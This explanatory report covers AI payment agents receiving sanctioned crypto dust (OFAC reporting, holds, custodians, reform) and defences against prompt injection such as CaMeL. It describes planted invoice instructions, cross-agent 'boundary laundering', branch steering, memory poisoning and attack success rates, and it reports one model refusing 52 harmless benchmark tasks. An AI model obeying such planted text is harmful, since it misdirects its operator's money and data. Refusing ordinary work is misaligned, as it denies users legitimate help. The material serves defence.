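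Ignoring the five-cent deposit causes no problems at first, and OFAC is unlikely to pursue anyone over it. But an agent that eventually spends its whole balance will spend the deposit too, and an operator with no procedure for handling it will also lack one for a $5,000 deposit. Enzer and colleagues warn that authorities may treat the lack of a way to escalate red flags as evidence of inadequate controls.

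Holding only the suspect amount takes away most of what the attacker could gain. The legal basis for doing this is good but incomplete. FAQ 646 suggests that the clean ether can stay in use, but it does not cover a single balance that mixes clean and blocked ether. Kraken restored its customers' accounts while holding only the dust, which is a useful precedent but not a ruling. A cautious operator could ask OFAC's compliance hotline about mixed balances before any dust arrives.

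### From deposit to report

The distributor could handle the five cents like this:

1. **Detect.** Ordinary software watches the ledger for deposits. It checks again just before every payment, so that the agent can't spend money that arrived a minute ago.
2. **Attribute.** The software compares the sender with the SDN List and with an analytics firm's data on unlisted addresses. It notes which of them produced the match, because an exact match with the list is much stronger evidence than an inference.
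3. **Set aside.** The software takes 0.00002 ether out of the agent's reach.
4. **Record.** It saves the transaction's identifier, the time, the amount, the dollar value, the sender's address and the screening result.
5. **Draft the report.** A language model can do this from the saved record, without reading any message attached to the transfer.
6. **Have a person approve it.** The person checks the match, decides whether the ether is blocked property and files the report within 10 business days of the deposit.
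7. **Continue.** The agent goes back to work as soon as the software has set the money aside, while the person is still reviewing the draft.

The language model only drafts the report. It cannot lift the hold, because a stranger might persuade it to do so. Mao and colleagues recommend more generally that the part of the system that reasons be kept separate from the part that controls the money.

TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* recommends automating detection and triage but leaving asset freezes to deliberate human review. An automatic hold on five cents is consistent with that advice if it is provisional. The software can release a provisional hold within minutes if the match is wrong, whereas property the firm has reported as blocked must go through OFAC's unblocking procedures.

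If the agent has already spent the deposit, the operator has a possible violation to disclose as well as a report to file. Enzer and colleagues advise setting up a voluntary disclosure procedure in advance, because agents transact too quickly for a firm to improvise one afterwards.

### Setting money aside on Bitcoin and Ethereum

A Bitcoin wallet keeps each payment it receives as a separate coin, and every outgoing payment lists the coins it spends. If the distributor's agent held five coins worth $10,000 each and received five cents, it would have six coins. The operator could mark the five-cent coin as unspendable with a feature that many wallets call coin control. This is free, and the public ledger would show that the coin never moved.

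The mark must be in the wallet software, since an agent usually asks the wallet to send an amount and lets the wallet pick the coins. Some wallets also combine small coins when fees are low, which would mix the dust with clean money.

On Ethereum the deposit simply changes the balance from 20 to 20.00002 ether. There are two ways to keep the extra amount apart.

With bookkeeping, the signing software enforces a floor by rejecting any payment that would leave less than 0.00002 ether after the network fee. A floor is free, takes effect immediately and also works for tokens such as USDC. Its weakness is that the blocked ether is separate only in the firm's records. A floor written into the agent's instructions would be weaker still, because the agent could ignore it.

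With a dedicated wallet, the firm sends 0.00002 ether to an address whose key the agent doesn't have. This is better evidence that the firm has denied everyone access. But the network fee can exceed five cents, and an attacker who sends hundreds of deposits can trigger hundreds of fees. A sensible compromise is to apply the floor immediately and move the accumulated amount in one weekly transfer.

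Neither method lowers the wallet's taint score. Under the proportional rule, the ether moved to the dedicated wallet has the same tiny tainted share as the ether left behind. An exchange that screens the main wallet will therefore see no difference, so the operator will need its own records to show what it did.

### Making the wallet harder to reach

An operator can avoid publishing its agent's address, or give each payer a fresh one. This protects against strangers who work from published lists of addresses. Fresh addresses also make dust easier to isolate on Ethereum, because a deposit to an empty address doesn't mix with other money.

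Keeping its address secret doesn't protect an agent for long if it pays people, since everyone it pays can see the address. An attacker could sell the agent something for a cent to find out where to send the dust. A business that sells to agents can't keep its address secret at all, because its customers need it to pay.

Fresh addresses also create work and can attract suspicion. Each Ethereum address may need its own ether for fees, and the operator has to keep watching old addresses because it still possesses any dust that arrives there. Screening software could flag an operator that constantly moves money between new addresses, because thieves split up stolen funds in a similar way.

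A contract wallet, a program on the blockchain that holds money, comes closer to truly refusing a transfer. Its developer can write it to reject plain transfers of ether or to accept them only from approved senders. A rejected transfer fails, and the ether stays with the sender.

An agent's wallet can't refuse most tokens. A USDC balance is an entry in a table kept by the USDC program, which can change the entry without approval from the recipient's wallet. Some NFT standards let a receiving program reject a transfer, but only if the sender uses the version of the transfer that checks whether the recipient accepts it.

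The wallet also cannot refuse all ether. Another program can self-destruct and send its ether to the wallet, and a block producer can direct its fees there. In both cases, the network adds the ether without running the wallet's code.

Refusing deposits has drawbacks for the owner too. Suppliers can't send refunds in ether unless the operator has approved them first. An attacker can also exploit overconfidence in this refusal, because a forced deposit doesn't trigger the wallet's usual record of an incoming payment. Software that watches only those records will miss the deposit, so it should compare the wallet's balance with the expected amount. On the other hand, forcing ether into a wallet that rejects it gives the owner good evidence that the deposit was unwelcome.

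### Screening before payment

Screening the recipient before each payment requires few resources and prevents the most serious mistake, paying a listed party. Enzer and colleagues suggest screening at several points: when the operator delegates authority to the agent, when software applies the spending policy and when the wallet signs. Screening can't stop dust from arriving, though, and an overcautious screen may reject a supplier whose wallet an attacker has tainted.

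The operator should also run its own screening before the agent sends the bank anything that counts as an instruction. According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a bank that receives a customer's instruction to wire money to a blocked person should block the funds and report them, but OFAC treats a mere inquiry differently. A stranger who tricks an agent into ordering a $5,000 wire to a blocked person could therefore get $5,000 of the operator's money frozen, even though the payment never went out.

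### What agent payment products screen for

In 2026, the main agent wallets screen outgoing transfers but differ in how they handle incoming ones. Coinbase's Agentic Wallet checks transfers against OFAC's lists and blocks matches before they reach the blockchain. It also screens for other high-risk counterparties. Coinbase's overview of the wallet does not cover deposits from strangers.

Circle, the company that issues USDC, likewise screens transfers from its Agent Wallets before submitting them. Operators can add limits and lists of approved recipients. Circle's *Custom policies* gives a default limit of 100 USDC a month, so the distributor would have to raise it considerably. The limit caps what a deceived agent can lose but has no effect on deposits.

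Circle's general rule on wallet deposits resembles the freeze-everything policy. Its *Compliance requirements* page says that if a wallet sends to or receives from an address on OFAC's list, Circle blocks the wallet from sending anything until it has reviewed the matter. In an earlier version of the page, Circle told customers to ask support to move the affected funds to a quarantine wallet, which would isolate the dust, but only after the lockout had begun.

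Customers who use Circle's separate screening service can choose, for each type of risk, whether to stop outgoing payments, freeze the wallet or just generate an alert, according to Circle's guide to the rules. Among the configurable sanctions rules, only the one for addresses owned by a sanctioned party is on by default. Rules for counterparties and more distant links are optional, which should limit the spread of taint through indirect links. But the rule that restricts wallets for dealing directly with a listed address is mandatory. The service screens both incoming and outgoing transactions, according to Circle's *Integrated Compliance Management*.

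The lockout rule appears to apply to Agent Wallets, because they are built on a type of Circle wallet that the screening service covers. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) states, however, that the company's sanctions measures do not enable it to "seize or freeze" assets in an Agent Wallet. Both can be true, because signing a payment requires two key shares, one of which is presumably Circle's, so the company could stop a wallet from paying by declining to take part. The terms also let Circle reject or delay requests and impose temporary holds. They cap its liability at $250, so a distributor with $50,000 stuck in a wallet should not expect compensation for lost business.

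The x402 payment system gives recipients a chance to refuse a payment. WalletConnect's *Stablecoin sanctions screening with confidence* points out that an ordinary stablecoin transfer arrives before the recipient can screen it. An x402 facilitator can screen the payer before it puts the transfer on the blockchain. Coinbase's facilitator declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. It has processed more than 100 million transactions and charges a tenth of a cent for each one after the first 1,000 a month.

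The refusal has two gaps. Coinbase notes elsewhere that anyone can run a facilitator, so screening depends on the provider and is not part of the protocol. An attacker can also bypass the facilitator by sending dust directly to the seller's address.

| Product | Payments the agent sends | Deposits from strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | Screens and blocks before submission | Not covered in the overview |
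| Circle Agent Wallets | Screens and blocks before submission | Possible lockout under Circle's general wallet rule |
| Coinbase x402 facilitator | Declines sanctioned or high-risk recipients | Declines x402 payments from such senders, but can't stop direct transfers |

Fireblocks, which supplies wallet technology to businesses, keeps spending caps, approved destinations and approval thresholds in policy rules outside the agent's code. If those rules also set the minimum balance that covers held funds, a confused agent couldn't spend below it. Before choosing any of these products, an operator should ask what happens to the rest of the balance when five cents arrives from a listed address.

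### Leaving custody to a regulated firm

A regulated custodian can take over most of the work. It holds the keys, screens deposits, isolates the dust and probably has to file the report. For a small firm with no compliance staff, that may be worth much more than the fees.

The drawback is that the custodian decides how much to freeze, and it may freeze too much, as Kraken did at first. The customer may also be slow to find out why. In FAQ 647, OFAC says an institution that blocks a customer's cryptocurrency "may" tell the customer, who has the right to apply for its release, but OFAC doesn't say there that the institution must.

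An operator can limit the damage by splitting the money. If the distributor kept $25,000 with each of two custodians, a single lockout would leave the agent with half its funds. The attacker could dust both accounts, but would first have to discover both deposit addresses. The operator could also try to negotiate a contract under which, where the law allows, the custodian freezes only the suspect deposit.

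### Keeping reports from piling up

An attacker who can't stop the agent may try to overwhelm the person who approves its reports. The Kraken campaign involved about 12,000 transfers. If the distributor received that many and someone spent ten minutes on each report, the reports would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

Letting the agent file reports automatically would save those hours, but a stranger could then cause the operator to file thousands of false reports by sending deposits that screening software wrongly links to a sanctioned party. The agent should therefore draft reports without filing them, group deposits from the same source, and stop producing separate drafts once the queue reaches a set length. The operator can then ask OFAC whether one report with a list of transfers would be enough.

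An attacker could exploit this kind of limit too, by sending thousands of one-cent deposits to push a $5,000 one past its deadline. To prevent this, the software should keep holding every suspect deposit after the drafting stops, and should sort the queue by value and deadline instead of order of arrival.

### A channel for legal notices

The operator needs a notice address that a person reads every working day. The agent should forward anything that looks like a legal notice there, whether it arrived by email or attached to a transfer, and should not reply to it, act on it or follow its links. The person can then check with the court or the sender whether the notice is genuine.

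A notice required by a contract can go to an agent instead of a person without anyone intending it. Under Circle's agent terms, either side must send the other a written notice of a dispute before starting arbitration. Circle sends its notices to the address on file for the account, and the other party has 60 days from the date of sending to settle the matter informally. If the distributor opened the account with its agent's email address, those 60 days could pass before any person saw the notice.

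A published channel is worth having because it gives honest senders somewhere better to write than the agent's inbox. It can also narrow the operator's duties, as it does for EU data requests. But it takes staff time, and attackers can fill it with fake notices. It also makes it easier to prove that a notice was delivered, so an operator that sets up a channel and then neglects it may be worse off than before.

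### Would changing the law help?

Operators can reduce the damage from dust, but only lawmakers and OFAC can change the duty it creates. Agents have no exemption yet, according to KPMG's *Your money, their agent*, which advises firms to build as if existing rules apply.

The simplest reform would be a minimum amount. For example, OFAC could require reports on unsolicited deposits only once they total $10 from one source. Criminals could split their money to stay below the minimum, as they could with a screening threshold, but this would matter less if the minimum removed only the reporting requirement and the money stayed frozen. A sanctioned party then couldn't use the exemption to pay anyone lawfully, and people who knowingly accept such payments probably don't report them now.

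The stronger objection is that OFAC would lose information. One report of a five-cent transfer is nearly useless, but a hundred from different firms could reveal a campaign. Regulators also seem reluctant to treat small violations as harmless, at least for stablecoin issuers. Subject to Inquiry's *OFAC Details Sanctions Compliance Expectations for the Stablecoin Industry* (2026) explains that proposed penalties for issuers with inadequate compliance programmes would apply even if any sanctions violations were trivially small ("de minimis").

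Batch reporting would give OFAC the same information with less paperwork. A recipient might file one list of small unsolicited deposits every three months. OFAC might then learn of an attack long after it had ended, but requiring an early report when the number or total value of deposits passed a set level would prevent most of this delay. A recipient could still forget a quarterly report as easily as an annual one, and batch reporting wouldn't help a firm that never noticed the deposits.

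A safe harbour would help that firm. It could protect recipients from penalties if they had not invited or used the money and reported it within 10 business days of discovering it. A business could arrange a payment from a sanctioned customer and call it unsolicited, but it would gain little if using the money ended the protection. A more serious problem is that firms would benefit from not checking their deposits, because the deadline runs from discovery. The protection could therefore require reasonable monitoring, such as a weekly check of deposits against the SDN List.

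That condition would create its own difficulty, because a voluntary standard can become an expected one. The rules proposed in 2026 for stablecoin issuers include a safe harbour for those that voluntarily report suspicious activity among later holders of their tokens. Mayer Brown (2026) warns that this may create an informal expectation that issuers report whatever they see. Similarly, a safe harbour for recipients who screen their deposits could make small firms that don't screen look negligent.

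The proposal would also require issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject prohibited transactions in their tokens, including transfers between later holders. An issuer could then stop sanctioned dust before it reached anyone's wallet, but an attacker could switch to bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer.

Of the three reforms, a safe harbour for recipients who leave the money untouched seems the most useful. It would protect people who did nothing wrong and keep the money frozen, which is the purpose of blocking. Batch reporting would complement it well. But neither would require a custodian to unlock an account, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent could still do so.

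## How can an agent be kept from acting on a stranger's words or data?

The most dependable protection is to decide what an agent will do before it reads anything a stranger wrote, and to have ordinary software check each action before it happens. Training and filtering make attacks less likely to succeed, but the model still makes the decision while reading the stranger's text. None of these defences removes a duty that begins when the agent receives a message or data, and the strictest can make an agent miss a genuine court order.

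### Training and filtering

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions. *AgentSys* (2026) describes training examples that put the user's instructions and outside data in separate slots, so that the model learns to follow only the user's instructions. Another method, Spotlighting, requires no retraining. It marks or encodes the outside text so that the model can tell where that text begins and ends.

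Some of the best results for trained models come from Anthropic's system cards, which report the company's tests of its new models. According to The Decoder, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.6% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had earlier called Mythos 5's score the lowest yet seen on that benchmark.

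Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence).

Results also depend on what the agent is doing and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported that the older Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so operators should give more weight to the figures for repeated attempts.

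Training can also make an agent worse at reporting attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious, and tested them with 4,300 human-written injections. Neither model sent the email the attackers wanted, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign, the version trained to resist them, flagged only 54.6%. An operator who has to explain an incident to OFAC would probably prefer the model that flagged more attacks.

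Filters examine outside text before the agent's model sees it, and block, mask or rewrite whatever looks like an instruction. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Only What You've Signed up For* that adaptive testing, in which attackers revise their text against the particular defence, has shown that such filters can be much weaker than tests with fixed sets of attacks suggest. Filters are also little help against an ordinary-looking invoice with a false address.

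### An invoice goes through CaMeL

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. One plans and acts but never sees outside text, and the other reads outside text but can't act. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning; Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works.

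Suppose the research firm tells its agent to pay new invoices from suppliers. A stranger sends a $180 invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier but gives a sanctioned party's address. The small print includes an instruction to email the agent's payment records to the sender.

1. The planning model sees the firm's instruction and a description of the agent's tools, but not the inbox. It writes a short program that fetches each invoice, extracts the supplier, amount and address, and makes the payment.
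2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and fills in those three fields.
3. The interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, stores each field with tags for where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program computes from a field inherits its tags.
4. Before the payment, a fixed rule checks the tool, the values and their tags. The firm's rule requires the address to come from its own supplier register. This one came from an email, so the interpreter refuses to pay.

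The note fails because the program has no step for emailing payment records, and the model that read the note can't add one. But separating the two models doesn't block the false address, which fits the plan, so only the tags and the rule stop the payment.

An example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. That rule would block every invoice, since the supplier always sets the amount. The firm could instead accept an amount from an invoice if it matches a purchase order. The rule would then block an invoice for something nobody ordered, even if it gave the supplier's real address.

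Tags record where an address came from, not who owns it. If the firm had entered a blocked person's address in its own register, CaMeL would treat the address as trusted, so the firm still needs a separate rule for sanctions screening.

CaMeL also trusts the descriptions of the agent's tools, because the planner needs them, so it probably wouldn't stop an attacker who had altered a description. Chen and colleagues found that attacks through an agent's tools succeeded more often than attacks through its surroundings, such as emails, but a stranger who can only send email can't change the tools.

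### What the protection costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel. Several agents shared each task, each running CaMeL separately. The study switched off the rules about data, so its results show only the drawbacks of planning before reading. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each, both with and without the rules.

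| Tasks | Model | Completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL, rules off | With CaMeL, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | Not tested |
| Mixed | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | Not tested |
| Mixed | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | Not tested |
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 66.7% | 37.5% |

The figures for Fable 5 leave out 52 harmless tasks that it refused, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

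Better models lose less, presumably because they better anticipate what might happen, but the trend is uneven. On another benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 87.5% to 82.1%.

Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can read a result and decide to take another step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that the planner wrote in advance. If a supplier replies that a corrected invoice will come tomorrow, and the plan has no branch for corrections, the agent may pay the wrong amount or stop.

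The rules about data reduce the agent's usefulness even more. Garby and colleagues found them so strict that they made many of the banking tasks impossible. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the agent look at each result before choosing its next step, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

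It is unclear whether CaMeL is still worth its drawbacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, because large-scale adaptive testing has broken every leading model it covered.

The main argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on how cleverly a stranger writes. This matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as a cryptocurrency payment. The research firm could sensibly use CaMeL for payments and leave comparing datasets to an ordinary agent that has no access to the wallet.

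### Gaps in CaMeL, and its successors

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. In the scenario, someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted text, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

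The researchers call this "boundary laundering". The research firm would have the same problem if one agent summarised invoices and another paid them. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it with any of the five models they tested. GPT-5.5 completed 66.0% of the ordinary tasks under multi-CaMeL, compared with 73.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately.

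Garby and colleagues found errors in the tagging. For example, CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of an untrusted value when a program inserts it into longer text. They designed a small programming language in which every value keeps its tag, and proved its security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the 16 banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and its rules on, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. These figures are rough because there were so few tasks.

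Randori does better partly because its planner can "endorse" a particular piece of outside data, which means allowing the program to act on it. The planner decides this before any outside text can influence it. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both involved a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

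Data tracking cannot make that task safe, because the user has left the choice of payee to the document. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and places it outside what the system is meant to prevent. An operator who tells an agent to "pay whatever comes in" makes the same mistake.

Cardei and colleagues apply fixed rules even earlier, while the model is writing the action. They use diffusion language models, which produce a rough version of the whole output and refine it repeatedly. At each refinement, their software removes forbidden tools and recipients. Attacks that adapted to this defence never succeeded when the rules for the task were accurate. The protection therefore depends on how well someone writes the rules, or how well a model infers them from the user's request.

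Fixed rules also limit the damage from data poisoning. For example, a planted note that a payee has passed sanctions screening has no effect if the payment rule accepts only the screening software's result. The rules help even if poisoned training data has corrupted the planner. In Garby and colleagues' system, even a fully compromised planner can't do anything that the rules on its tools forbid, unless it endorses untrusted data.

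### Approvals and memories

A person's approval is most useful just before an irreversible step. An agent at Mao and colleagues' Level 1, which leaves exceptions to people, might make 100 payments a day and ask about only the three that go to new addresses. If it asked about all 100, the person would probably soon approve them without looking.

The approval has to arrive through a channel that outsiders can't use, because an attacker could send an email saying that the manager has agreed. The person approving it also needs to see the payment address and its source, not just the agent's summary of the invoice.

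Before the agent starts work, Nikolaou and colleagues' system can check that the planner's program includes the approval step. It converts the program into a map of every path the program could take, and tests the map against rules such as "no payment to a new address before approval". If a path breaks a rule, the system describes it to the planner, which tries to repair the program. Because the map simplifies loops, the system sometimes rejects a safe program.

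Stored memories need their own checks, because an agent may act on a planted note long after the document that contained it is gone. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduce the number of false notes an assistant saves, but are unreliable across models and against adaptive attacks. In some products, a check during the conversation can't stop false notes from being saved, because a separate program writes the memories afterwards.

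Expiry should help with notes the agent rarely needs. If notes about suppliers lapse after 30 days, one planted in January can't affect a payment in March. But the attacker can send another document, and a note can cause harm within the 30 days. The operator could also have someone review new notes each week, with each note's source shown beside it. A note about a supplier's payment address that came from an outsider's PDF should then be easy to spot.

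### Reading a legal notice without obeying it

CaMeL would have stopped the false invoice, but the research firm would still have had to report the few cents sent from a sanctioned address.

CaMeL's main guarantee is that outside text can't add a step to the agent's plan, but a valid court order or data request is outside text that should add one. An agent told only to pay invoices would not act on a court order that arrived in its inbox.

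The operator can resolve much of the conflict by writing the extra steps in advance:

1. The mail software saves each message and its time of arrival before any model reads it.
2. A model without tools chooses one label from a fixed list of six: court paper, request for personal data, takedown notice, misdirected confidential papers, other legal notice, or not legal.
3. Ordinary software looks up the label in a table that the firm's lawyers wrote. For a request for personal data, the table might name the privacy officer and set a deadline one month after arrival.
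4. The software sends the original message to that person and keeps the case open until the person closes it.

A stranger can influence which row of the table applies but can't write a new row. The label carries only about 2.6 bits of information because it is one choice among six. Garby and colleagues describe a similar exception in FIDES, another design that separates planning from reading. FIDES can let values from a small, fixed set past its checks because they can have only limited influence. However, this limit applies to each message separately, and an attacker can send many messages.

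Nikolaou and colleagues' method could keep a plan from leaving out the notice. One of their examples, for a security team, requires that someone resolve or escalate every incident ticket before the agent finishes. An operator could require the same for legal notices. This would guarantee that the plan includes handing the notice to a person, but not that the person reads it.

The fixed list also helps when papers are sent to the wrong law firm. Only the label leaves the reading model, so the contents don't spread into summaries and draft arguments that the firm would later have to track down. A trading firm could isolate inside information the same way, which would help it show that the information never reached the part of the system that trades.

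### Where the separation fails

The reading model can choose the wrong label, either by mistake or because a stranger misled it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls such an attack "branch steering". The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The planner included a sensible step for closing cookie pop-ups, so an advertisement disguised as one could get the agent to click through to an attacker's website without adding anything to the plan.

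A hostile litigant could similarly make a real court paper look like marketing. The agent would file it under "not legal", and the firm would miss a deadline.

Operators can reduce this risk by accepting more false alarms. Suppose a firm receives 200 messages a day and 50 genuine legal notices a year. A model that misses 2% of the notices will miss about one a year. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other messages, someone has to read two extra messages a day, which is little work for catching most of the notices. The firm could also run a simple search for court names and case numbers, and forward any message that either the model or the search flags. But Foerster and colleagues devised attacks against both of the cross-checks they examined, so a second check won't catch everything.

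Even with a correct label, the firm still has to work out how to comply. A request for personal data specifies whose data to send and often where to send it, and both details come from a stranger. The rule for invoices also works here. The agent may prepare a reply to a contact address the firm already holds, and a person handles the rest. A court order is harder because its effect depends on whom it names, which assets it covers and what exceptions it allows, and software can't work these out from the label "court paper".

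If the agent acted on the text of a court order, anyone who could write a convincing forgery could control it. But if the agent waited for a person to review the order, the firm may breach a genuine one that took effect on delivery. A temporary hold on the asset named in the order would shorten the time the firm risks a breach, but it would also let a forger freeze that asset until someone checked with the court. Most firms would probably do better to have a person read such papers the same day and to reserve automatic holds for orders that concern large sums.

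Labelling also creates a record that could count against the firm. If the software labels a message "court paper" on Monday and nobody opens it until Friday, a court might well treat the firm as having known about it since Monday.
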